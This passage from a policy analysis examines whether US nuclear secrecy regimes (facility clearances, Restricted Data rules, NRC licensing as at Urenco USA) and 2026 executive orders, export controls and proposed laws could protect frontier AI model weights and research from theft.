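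The two remedies for a controlling investor trade off the investor's control against the company's access to classified information. Under a special security agreement, the investor still has a say in running the business. But officials may have to determine that access is in the national interest before the company can see Top Secret information or Restricted Data, and the Department of Energy must agree to that determination if it covers Restricted Data. A proxy agreement removes this limit on access, but the investor gives up almost all control. The investor keeps a veto over a few major decisions, such as selling or merging the company, mortgaging its assets or filing for bankruptcy.

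Most of these agreements also change the company's daily operations. Every arrangement except a simple board resolution requires a permanent committee of cleared directors to oversee security and meet with government officials at least once a year. The company must separate its networks from the foreign owner's and generally can't share a building with the owner. DCSA sets five-year terms for special security agreements and proxy agreements.

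### The test applied to an AI developer

The largest AI developers have raised money abroad. Anthropic's investors include the sovereign wealth funds of Singapore and Qatar, and OpenAI's include SoftBank of Japan and MGX, an investment company from Abu Dhabi. If such a fund owned 5 percent of a developer and couldn't appoint a director, a board resolution might be enough, although officials would count state ownership against the fund. If a later funding round gave the fund a board seat, the developer would have to report the change and would probably need a security control agreement.

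Under Part 117, foreign influence can come through contracts and debts as well as shares, so a developer that rented much of its computing power from a Gulf state could have a problem even if no foreigner owned a share. Officials might ask it to reduce its foreign income, rewrite a loan or physically separate the staff who do classified work.

A cleared company can employ any number of foreigners under the rules, but it must keep them away from classified information. Its technology control plan would include distinctive badges, escorts and separate work areas. In rare cases the government lets a non-citizen with urgently needed skills see specified classified information, but never Top Secret information, Restricted Data or intelligence. A Canadian researcher who invented a model's training method could therefore be unable to help when the model failed on a nuclear weapons problem.

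A developer could limit the disruption by putting its classified work into a subsidiary with its own head and American staff. The government assesses a parent and subsidiary separately, and decides whether the parent also needs a clearance. The rest of the company could then keep its foreign researchers and usual way of working, but the commercial model weights would also stay there, outside the cleared subsidiary.

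A facility clearance, step two on the five-step scale, helps a company's own security somewhat, because an agency can show classified warnings to the company's cleared managers. But the clearance doesn't turn the company's secrets into government secrets, even if the company wants it to.

Under Part 117, a contractor that thinks its own work should be classified protects it as if it were secret and asks the interested agency to decide. The agency can classify the work only if the work contains classified information the contractor had already received, and if the government at least partly owns or controls the work or had it produced. A model that a company trains on public data with its own money meets neither condition.

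### Nuclear companies that can apply for themselves

Under the access-permit rules in the eCFR, a company that wants nuclear secrets for civil purposes can apply in its own name, without a sponsor. It must explain how it would use the data in its business. The available subjects range from uranium enrichment to reactors for rockets. Foreign companies and individuals who aren't US citizens can't apply. A permit normally lasts two years, and the company pays for its employees' clearances. A permit for detailed enrichment data usually costs another $25,000.

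DOE's *Safeguarding of Restricted Data by Access Permittees* (2017) requires the department to approve the company's security procedures before the company receives any data, and to inspect the company's building before approving it as a secure facility. The company can't process Restricted Data on a computer without the department's approval. Any armed guards it needs must hold clearances and carry at least a 9 mm handgun.

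If the department withdraws its approval on security grounds, the company must immediately hand over all its Restricted Data, both what it received and what it developed under the permit. It could therefore lose the results of its own research. A similar rule for AI might require a developer to hand over its model weights.

Very few companies have operated under these rules. When the Department of Energy (DOE) revised them in 2017, it said there were usually between zero and five permit holders. DOE's 2026 plan to give regulations expiry dates included both the rules on permits and those on safeguarding the data.

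Companies with an NRC license follow the Code of Federal Regulations' *Facility Security Clearance and Safeguarding of National Security Information and Restricted Data* (Part 95). A licensee that needs the NRC's classified information must request a facility clearance and submit its security plan, a floor plan and details of foreign ownership. The NRC can grant access to Secret information but not Top Secret. The license largely takes the place of a sponsor, because the company needs the information for an activity that the NRC already regulates, but AI developers have no equivalent license.

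Part 95 gives the NRC close control over a private site. The company needs approval before it moves classified work to another room, and it must report suspected theft or espionage within an hour. For most of the rules, a deliberate violation is a crime. The company also can't decide what is secret. If its engineers produce something that looks classified, they must mark and protect it until an NRC classifier has reviewed it.

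### Urenco USA

The enrichment plant at Eunice, New Mexico, is the only commercial one operating in North America, according to Urenco USA. It enriches uranium gas in centrifuges and sells the product mostly to companies that run nuclear power stations. Its NRC license lasts until June 2040.

Louisiana Energy Services, a private company, owns and runs the gas centrifuge plant. It belongs to the European group Urenco, which is owned one-third each by the British and Dutch governments, with two German energy companies owning the rest. The NRC's staff nevertheless concluded in May 2006 that the company met the requirements on foreign ownership, according to the NRC's *Louisiana Energy Services (LES) Gas Centrifuge Facility*. The United States had already agreed with Britain, the Netherlands and Germany, in the 1992 Treaty of Washington, to allow the use of Urenco's centrifuges on American soil,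 according to Power Magazine. An AI developer partly owned by a foreign state would have no such treaty to rely on.

The centrifuge technology belongs to Enrichment Technology Company, a joint venture between Urenco and the French nuclear company Orano. Because the technology concerns the production of special nuclear material, its sensitive details are Restricted Data in the United States. The owners can profit from the design, but they can't publish those details or show them to an uncleared engineer.

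The NRC decides on clearances for the plant's employees after federal investigators have checked them. It also approves the plant's classified networks, and in July 2021 it allowed them to operate temporarily under certain conditions (Bartlett, *Summary of Closed Call Held with Louisiana Energy Services d.b.a. Urenco USA*). Three enrichment companies, including Urenco USA, attended a workshop that October on the NRC's role in approving such networks (Everly, *Summary of Authorizing Official Workshop Held with Fuel Cycle Enrichment Licensees*).

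The NRC inspects Louisiana Energy Services under rules that cover small lapses as well as espionage. In September 2019 the NRC cited the company for the actions of a contractor's employee, who had deliberately taken a classified component from storage and put it in a colleague's lunchbox. The component then left the site.

The company pays the cost of following the secrecy rules, unlike the contractor at Los Alamos. The NRC charges license holders for inspections and for processing clearances, and the company must recover the money from its customers.

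Urenco can sell enriched uranium without revealing how to build its centrifuges, because a buyer can't work out the design from the uranium. An AI developer also sells a product, its model's answers, while trying to keep the model secret. But the answers reveal more than the uranium does, because a rival can use them to train an imitation.

Like Urenco USA, some other private enrichment companies have foreign owners. An Australian company owns 51 percent of Global Laser Enrichment and a Canadian company owns 49 percent, according to the NRC. Global Laser Enrichment uses the SILEX process, which the government classified even though it came from private research. In March 2026, an American subsidiary of Orano, a company mostly owned by the French state, applied to the NRC for a license to build a centrifuge plant.

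### AI models on classified government computers

AI developers have begun to put copies of their models on government-protected computers. OpenAI's models run on Los Alamos's Venado supercomputer, which the laboratory moved to a classified network in 2025. In November 2024, Anthropic, Amazon and the software company Palantir announced that defense and intelligence agencies could use Claude models in a cloud approved for data classified up to Secret. OpenAI agreed in February 2026 to supply models for the Pentagon's classified network.

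| Arrangement | Copy under government protection | Copies outside it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models on Venado | The copy on the laboratory's classified network | OpenAI's own copies, including those that serve the public |
| Company models on Pentagon classified networks | The copy in the approved classified environment | The developer's original, its backups and the copies in commercial clouds |
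| Private AI data center on Energy Department land | None, unless the tenant does classified work there | All the tenant's commercial copies |

Most of the powers that protect bomb designs also protect the copy on Venado, and prosecutors could bring stronger charges against someone who broke into the classified network to take it. But a spy would do better to steal an identical file from a commercial server.

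CSIS sees the same danger in the wider partnerships between AI companies and the laboratories. As the laboratories become harder to break into, foreign hackers have more reason to attack the companies and cloud services that share data with them. Each new partner gives hackers another possible way in. Even at the laboratories, some systems used for AI training and collaboration are outside the closed networks.

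CSIS also suggests that these partnerships could deter some attacks. If an intrusion aimed at commercial AI secrets happened near a weapons laboratory, the United States might mistake it for spying on nuclear systems and respond more forcefully. That risk could make a foreign state hesitate, but the mistake could also cause a dangerous escalation. The deterrent effect would be weakest at ordinary commercial data centers, where most copies of the weights are.

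The classified clouds are a better model for a developer than Venado because private companies run them. Amazon has separate data centers for Secret and Top Secret government work, with cleared staff and no connection to the public internet. A private company can therefore operate large computers under federal secrecy rules without relying on the Atomic Energy Act. But these data centers exist to serve government customers, so a developer couldn't use one to serve the public or move its commercial training there just to get stronger protection.

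The protected copy of the model is most useful for guarding secrets that the government adds, such as classified reports that officials let the model read. The classified system keeps those reports from the developer's uncleared staff but does little to protect the developer's weights from a foreign state.

### AI data centers on federal land

In July 2025 the Department of Energy chose four of its sites for private AI data centers and power plants: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. All four have a nuclear history, and some still do classified work. A company with a data center there would not necessarily share in the government's secrecy.

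Leasing federal land doesn't make a tenant's files government information, so Executive Order 13526 doesn't cover a commercial model on leased land. The definition of Restricted Data doesn't cover the model either, because that definition depends on what the data is about, not where it is kept.

Global Laser Enrichment has bought 665 acres beside the former federal enrichment plant at Paducah and plans to build its own plant there, according to World Nuclear News' *GLE submits full application for laser enrichment facility licence*. If that plant and an AI developer's project on the neighboring federal land both go ahead, the secrets of the laser process will be Restricted Data even though they are held on private land, while the developer's model weights on federal land will be an ordinary trade secret.

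Leasing federal land could still improve a developer's physical security. The federal trespass law covers property under the Department of Energy's control, so the department might be able to apply it to a leased site by posting the required notices. The department could also write security conditions into the lease, such as inspections or checks on visitors. A company might accept these conditions so that its site would count as secure, but violating them would be a breach of contract, not a secrecy offense.

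A tenant with a facility clearance could do classified work in part of its data center. This would protect that work for the government, as it would on private land, but would not make the rest of the building any more secret.

### How far the uranium precedent goes

Urenco USA shows that private investors, and even foreign governments, can own a plant whose technology federal law keeps secret. The company can sell to commercial customers and pay for its own security. AI weights could therefore get stronger legal protection without public ownership, provided that Congress first made them secret by statute, which is step four of the scale.

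The statute is also why Urenco obeys the security rules. The company can't run its centrifuges without access to Restricted Data, so it would have to stop operating if the NRC withdrew its clearance. An AI developer that lost its facility clearance could keep training its commercial models. Under a voluntary scheme with the same security rules, a developer could leave when the rules became too expensive.

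Rules like Part 95 would disrupt an AI developer's research far more than they disrupt an enrichment plant. Centrifuge designs change slowly, and few engineers outside the industry need to know them. AI developers release new models every few months, and their researchers often move to competitors, taking their knowledge of the methods with them.

Secrecy has also failed to protect this centrifuge technology. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a subcontractor of Urenco's Dutch partner. The centrifuge designs were classified under Dutch law, but the subcontractor did not stop him from seeing them, though he wasn't supposed to. Khan took the knowledge home, helped Pakistan build a nuclear weapon, and later supplied centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

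## Government orders and laws that could extend these powers to AI developers

Urenco's centrifuge designs are secret in the United States because Congress made nuclear information secret. Congress has passed no such law for AI, so the government has used its existing powers. In 2026 it offered developers help against spies, briefly restricted foreigners' access to two commercial models, and reportedly asked companies to stop one kind of research. These measures did not make any company's model weights a government secret.

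### Executive Order 14409: a classified test and voluntary access

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an order President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, sorts AI models by how well they can hack computers. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test. The NSA's director decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

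Designation doesn't make a model secret, and the weights remain ordinary company property. The test is classified, though, so engineers without clearances may never see how officials measured their own model. Rules on confidentiality, insider risk and nondisclosure require agencies to protect whatever a developer shows them, but they don't cover the copies the developer keeps, which a thief would probably look for first.

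The order also disclaims any power to require a license, preclearance or permit for developing or publishing a model. A company could learn that its model was one of the best hacking tools in existence and post the weights online the next day without violating the order, whereas a physicist with a new warhead design is not free to publish it.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if major developers stay out. It also warns that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems gives hackers another target. A company that takes part could therefore have more places to defend.

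Officials may have more influence in practice than the order gives them. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. VandeHei doesn't name the models or the sources, so outsiders can't check this. The NSA's deputy director had already said in August that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, but didn't name the companies in the testing program (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). A company that sells to the government has good reason to agree when officials ask for a delay, but delaying a release doesn't stop anyone from stealing the model in the meantime.

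### NSPM-11: help for willing companies

Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. Section 4(c) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) told the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" within 120 days. The partnerships may include:

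- sharing threat intelligence;
- helping to vet personnel;
- improving the physical security and cybersecurity of data centers;
- staging joint mock attacks on AI systems;
- doing security research that companies can't undertake alone.

Vetting is the most valuable item on this list for a developer, because only the government can check intelligence files. But the memorandum doesn't specify what the help would include, so agencies could comply by sharing only threat intelligence. The memorandum gives companies no right they could enforce in court, and any spending depends on funding from Congress.

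Even under a generous vetting program, a developer that rejected someone on officials' quiet advice would still have to defend its decision under discrimination law. NSPM-11 doesn't require AI companies to hire only citizens, so it doesn't give them the legal exception that lets weapons laboratories do so. The rejected candidate would have no right to a hearing or appeal, unlike someone refused a Q clearance.

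The 120 days ended on October 3, 2026, and the agencies do not appear to have published any partnership agreement, list of partners or vetting procedure. The partnerships were to run through the NSA's AI Security Center. The center seems to have a new name, since NSA (2026) announced in October that its "Super Intelligence Security Center" had joined other agencies in advising organizations on AI incidents. The most direct public evidence of partnerships is the NSA's December statement that it was working with AI companies against foreign spies. This suggests that some partnerships exist, but not that any company's staff has been through government vetting.

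Section 4(b) could eventually matter more. It asked officials for a plan to give national security agencies enough computing power, including new high-security AI facilities. If the government built these facilities and let developers store unreleased models there, they would resemble the government-owned data centers that Nevo proposed. The memorandum doesn't promise developers any space in them.

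### The export-control letter of June 2026

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed an order disclaiming mandatory licenses, the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic requiring licenses for foreign persons' access to two of its models. It lifted the requirement on June 30. The requirement didn't legally conflict with the order, because the disclaimer covers only the order's own section on frontier models and doesn't change export law. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how such a demand affects companies' willingness to cooperate voluntarily.

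This letter came closer to a compulsory secrecy rule than any other measure the government took in 2026. Export controls can apply inside the United States, since showing controlled technology to a foreign engineer in San Francisco counts as a deemed export. A willful violation can bring 20 years in prison, five more than economic espionage. The government can also act quickly, because a letter to one company needs no public comment period. It had tried a general rule in January 2025 that would have required licenses to export the unpublished weights of the largest models, but said that May that it would not enforce the rule.

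But export law protects against only some leaks. It doesn't stop an American employee from showing the weights to another American who has no reason to see them, and it doesn't require anyone to pass a background check. Export rules also generally exempt software and technology that the owner has published, so a developer might be allowed to release its weights to everyone even if sending them privately to a laboratory in Beijing could be a crime.

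Such a letter is a heavy burden for a developer with foreign staff and customers. The developer may have to cut off those customers and some of its researchers until licenses arrive, whereas a laboratory can keep foreigners away from warhead designs without losing sales.

### The NSA and code-breaking research

AI companies told officials in 2026 that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. According to VandeHei, the administration asked them to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China could steal it.

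Two unnamed people then told Reuters that the NSA was considering three restrictions, as described in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), which carries the Reuters story of December 6:

1. people in the AI industry would need government clearances for sensitive cryptography work;
2. the NSA would get a first look at any significant code-breaking result;
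3. companies would limit their customers' ability to search for weaknesses in encryption.

The sources said Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused their research at the NSA's request. Reuters couldn't establish whether the proposals would become formal rules or who would enforce them. The NSA replied two days later that it was "not slowing down advances in technology", according to Lotz. *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) noted that the agency did not say whether it had asked for a pause.

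A clearance requirement of this kind would go well beyond existing practice. The NSA has no general power to demand clearances from researchers who use only their employer's money and public mathematics. In 1981 a study group of academics and officials settled for asking cryptographers to voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publishing. The companies' pause seems to rest on the same kind of cooperation, so it can end whenever one of them withdraws.

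Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accepts that the government should decide how companies do this research and who sees the results. However, *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports that industry leaders and independent experts believe such controls would hurt national security. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research instead: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones.

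Soghoian is right that nobody can own a mathematical fact, but a few months of secrecy could still help if banks and governments used the time to replace the weak encryption. This is a reason to withhold a particular attack for a limited time. It is a much weaker reason to keep uncleared people out of the whole field, because the defenders also need cryptographers who can find weaknesses. Some of those cryptographers are foreigners, who could lose access to their own results.

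### Secrecy through a contract or a patent application

The NSA could lawfully impose most of its proposals by hiring the companies. If it paid a developer to look for weaknesses in encryption and supplied classified information for the work, officials could classify the results and require clearances for everyone involved. The NSA would also see the findings first, because it would be the customer. The contract would protect that research project very well, but not the developer's commercial model. A company could also refuse the contract and continue its own research.

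Patent law lets the government impose secrecy on inventions that it neither paid for nor owns. Under 35 U.S.C. 181, the patent office shows defense agencies any application whose publication might harm national security. If an agency's head concludes that publication would do so, the Commissioner for Patents must order the inventor to keep the invention secret, and the office withholds the patent. An order normally lasts a year, but the government can renew it repeatedly. Someone who knows of the order and deliberately discloses the invention can go to prison for up to two years. The inventor can claim compensation from the government.

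George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received such an order in 1978 after applying for a patent on an encryption device. The university protested, and the government withdrew the order within weeks. The government can therefore already impose secrecy on private technology unrelated to nuclear weapons without a new law.

AI developers can mostly avoid secrecy orders by not applying for patents. They have little reason to patent an important training method, since the patent office would normally publish it, and model weights would be hard to patent. In theory, a developer could file an application in the hope of receiving a secrecy order. But the order would carry a weaker criminal penalty than trade-secret theft does, and the developer would need permission to share its own method. It also would not bind a competitor who discovered the method independently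 and did not know about the order.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with Trump. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later.

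The companies' own security chiefs currently approve their systems, a weakness that an outside auditor could correct. If the standards cover model weights, an auditor might find that too many engineers can copy them. But the accord can't give the auditor access to intelligence files or the power to shut down a computer. A company that ignored the findings would risk embarrassment, and perhaps a lawsuit over misleading the public, but not the penalties that a laboratory contractor faces.

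### What Congress has passed and proposed

The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025, directs the Pentagon to develop security requirements for the AI it buys. The requirements must cover insider threats, theft and supply chain weaknesses, and the Pentagon can write them into its contracts. The law's intelligence provisions require the NSA to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from foreign states. Neither the requirements nor the guidance is binding on companies that don't sell to the Pentagon.

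For fiscal year 2027, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes a bill, S. 4615, that the committee sent to the full Senate on August 5. It still needed votes in both chambers. Several of its sections would affect AI developers:

| Section | What it would do | Effect on secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| 606 | Create an intelligence community counterintelligence office at the Commerce Department | Could help officials judge export cases |
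| 701 | Start a three-year NSA pilot program for sharing threat information with developers of advanced AI | Warnings about spies, but no new duty to protect weights |
| 704 | Have the NSA's AI center offer researchers a place to study AI security, including tests before release | Better knowledge of how to defend models |
| 709 | Require an intelligence analysis at least 90 days before the Commerce Department licenses AI exports | Slower approval for foreign access |

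Section 701 would partly fill the gap that left Nvidia's directors relying on officials' assurances. It would produce warnings about individual employees only if the NSA chose to share them. Section 709 could make a letter like the one to Anthropic far more disruptive. If the section applied to licenses for access to a model, foreign researchers and customers could wait three months even when nobody objected to them.

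The Congressional Research Service cites two other proposals, both on testing. A House bill would require developers to evaluate certain models before deployment, and a discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, covers transparency and security testing. Neither would make AI information secret by law, as the Atomic Energy Act did for bomb designs.

### Could Congress make AI research secret?

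*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how courts might treat a law that classified AI research the way the Atomic Energy Act classifies nuclear research. Mark and Scher favor restrictions on dangerous AI, so they have little reason to exaggerate the legal obstacles.

In their view, the government would need a new act of Congress to classify such research. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great economic or political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court used the doctrine to reject a plan that would have pushed power companies from coal toward cleaner energy, because the Clean Air Act didn't clearly allow it. Private investment in AI exceeded $100 billion in 2024, and no statute clearly authorizes an agency to classify privately funded AI research.

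A president would most likely turn to the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the government put its own orders ahead of other customers' and collect information from companies. Mark and Scher argue that the act exists to secure supplies for national defense, not to keep information from the public. A president might use it to make cloud companies serve approved customers first or report large training runs. Using it to make a training method secret would require a much looser reading of the law.

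The administration could argue that the major questions doctrine doesn't apply to national security. Justice Kavanaugh wrote in 2025 that the Supreme Court had never applied it to national security or foreign policy. But in February 2026 the court ruled that an emergency-powers law didn't authorize the president's tariffs, and three of the six justices in the majority relied partly on the doctrine. A president who used an old statute to classify an industry's research therefore could not count on winning in court. A new act of Congress could supply the missing authority, but it would not resolve the constitutional problem.

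The First Amendment limits what Congress itself can do. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat the parts of an AI system differently:

| Material | Likely protection as speech | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Probably none | They instruct a machine, and people don't discuss them number by number |
| Training algorithms | Probably protected | Engineers write, read and discuss them as text |
| Research papers | Protected, though perhaps less so for commercial research | They communicate ideas to other people |

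This division comes largely from a case about encryption. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written, with a paper explaining it. Export rules treated the program as a weapon and required a license. A federal district court held in 1996 that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, the government relaxed its rules, and no higher court settled the question.

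The Ninth Circuit expressly gave no opinion on object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, because Bernstein's case didn't involve any. Mark and Scher overstate the ruling when they write that the court refused to protect object code. Their comparison of weights with object code is still reasonable, but the precedent behind it is weaker than they suggest.

A court could also treat publishing model weights as protected speech, because researchers publish them so that other scientists can study how models work, and a model's whole purpose may be to produce language. The government could probably still restrict weights more easily than papers, because courts often uphold rules aimed at what software does. Mark and Scher cite the case of an engineer accused of illegally exporting software that simulated a nuclear reactor. The engineer argued that code is speech, but in 2008 a district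 court let the indictment stand.

Research papers would be the hardest to restrict. A ban on publishing them would be a prior restraint, which courts normally allow only if publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. The main precedent is the injunction in *United States v. Progressive*, which concerned a weapon whose destructive power nobody doubted. Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that AI had not yet demonstrated anything comparable.

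The government has better evidence now, at least for some research. A judge could more easily understand the danger of a method for breaking a cipher that banks use than the predicted danger of superintelligence. But OpenAI and Anthropic have said the weaknesses they found pose no immediate threat, which would make it harder for the government to prove immediate harm. An ordinary improvement in training would be even harder to ban, because any damage would depend on what somebody later built with it.

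Supporters of a secrecy law could also cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). The Supreme Court upheld a ban on training terrorist organizations, even in peaceful ways of resolving disputes, without requiring proof of an imminent attack. The ruling helps the government defend a ban on teaching a hostile military how to train models, but it helps much less with a ban on publishing to the general public, because the plaintiffs wanted to work directly with the banned groups.

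The government could instead restrict only people who agree to secrecy. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's promise to let the agency review any book before publication. The government could offer developers intelligence and vetting on condition that selected employees made a similar promise. This would avoid much of the dispute over born-secret research, but it would give up the most distinctive feature of Restricted Data, since an independent researcher who had promised nothing could still publish the same method.

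### What an AI secrecy law would cover

Congress could define nuclear secrets by subject in 1946 because very few people outside government programs knew how to make a bomb. A law covering "all data concerning" the training of advanced AI would include university courses, published papers and software that thousands of companies use. Graduate schools teach many of the methods used in commercial models. The government could not make those methods secret, and a company might not be able to tell which small changes to a public method were illegal to discuss.

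A threshold based on computing power would be clearer. Congress could cover any model whose training used more than a stated number of calculations, so a company would know in advance whether the law applied. But this measures the size of the training run rather than what the model can do, so as training methods improve, companies can build equally dangerous models below the threshold. The threshold also wouldn't cover the methods themselves, which may be short enough to write on one page.

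Testing models for dangerous abilities would track the risk more closely, and Executive Order 14409 has already created a classified test for hacking. A secrecy law could build on that test, but a developer can't reliably obey a law if it isn't allowed to know which models the law covers, so officials would have to notify the company before any penalties applied. The test would also need to cover other dangerous abilities, since a model that designs weapons or speeds up AI research might be only moderately good at hacking.

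The narrowest workable law would probably cover the unpublished weights of a model that the government had tested and designated by written notice. Such a law would resemble the Energy Department's rule that only its two top officials can classify private nuclear work. Congress could let the developer keep selling the model's answers, much as Urenco sells enriched uranium while keeping its centrifuges secret. If the government also stopped the sales, the developer might demand compensation, because the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that the Constitution can protect trade secrets as property.

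Such a law would be easiest to defend if it covered only model weights, which companies can already guard with locks, logs and limits on copying. That version would not cover training methods. Congress could add a few unpublished methods, but each addition would bring the law closer to restricting ordinary science.

### Mandatory security without legal secrecy

Congress could instead require developers to protect their models well without classifying anything. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven American systems for enforcing security, including those for nuclear, chemical and health care companies, and interviewed experts. The RAND study sets out four approaches for AI:

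| Approach | What would create it | What happens to a company that fails | RAND's rating for security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | An act of Congress | Penalties and possible suspension of operations | High |
| Authorization to sell AI to the government | Federal purchasing rules | Loss of the authorization | Medium |
| Industry certification | Agreement among companies | Loss of the certificate | Medium to low |
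| Voluntary cooperation | Agencies and willing companies | Nothing | Low |

NSPM-11 and the White House accord are forms of voluntary cooperation, and the Pentagon's new security requirements resemble the authorization approach. Only the government-enforced standards would apply to every high-risk developer, including those that don't want federal contracts. Mitch and colleagues propose that a new institute in the Commerce Department run this system. Developers would register their models, submit security plans for approval and report incidents. Government staff would inspect developers' buildings and try to break into their systems. A developer that didn't correct its failures could face rising penalties, and the institute could suspend its operations.

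That last power would matter more to a developer than losing a facility clearance, which would end only its classified business. Through the inspections, an outsider would also do the job that the federal authorizing official does at Los Alamos. The rules would raise far fewer First Amendment problems than a secrecy law because they would govern how a company stores a file and who can copy it, not what anyone may publish.

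According to the RAND study, this approach would also place the heaviest burden on companies. Rules strict enough to stop a foreign intelligence service could drive out smaller developers, or slow American companies but not their foreign competitors. Mitch and colleagues think the choice should depend on how dangerous policymakers expect AI to become. If they expect a catastrophe, the burden may be justified. If they expect more moderate risks, certification or cooperation would be the better choice.

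Rulemaking is also slow. Mark and Scher write that the White House can take up to 90 days to review a major rule before the public sees it. Public comment usually takes another 30 to 60 days, and the final review can take 90 more. A rule could spend up to 240 days in these stages alone, while developers release new models every few months. Agencies can already skip public comment in some emergencies and for military matters, and Congress could shorten the process. Congress could also put lasting goals in the law, such as withstanding a theft attempt by a foreign state, and let inspectors update the technical details.

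Mandatory standards would still leave out most of the laboratories' legal powers. They could require a company to screen its staff, but would not by themselves give the company access to intelligence files or give rejected candidates a fair hearing. They would not let its guards make federal arrests or disable drones. Leaking the weights to a journalist might still not be a federal crime. The company could still publish its training method, and so could competitors who worked it out themselves. The institute could order a careless developer to stop training its models, but it could not transfer them to a more careful developer, whereas the government can replace the contractor that runs Los Alamos.
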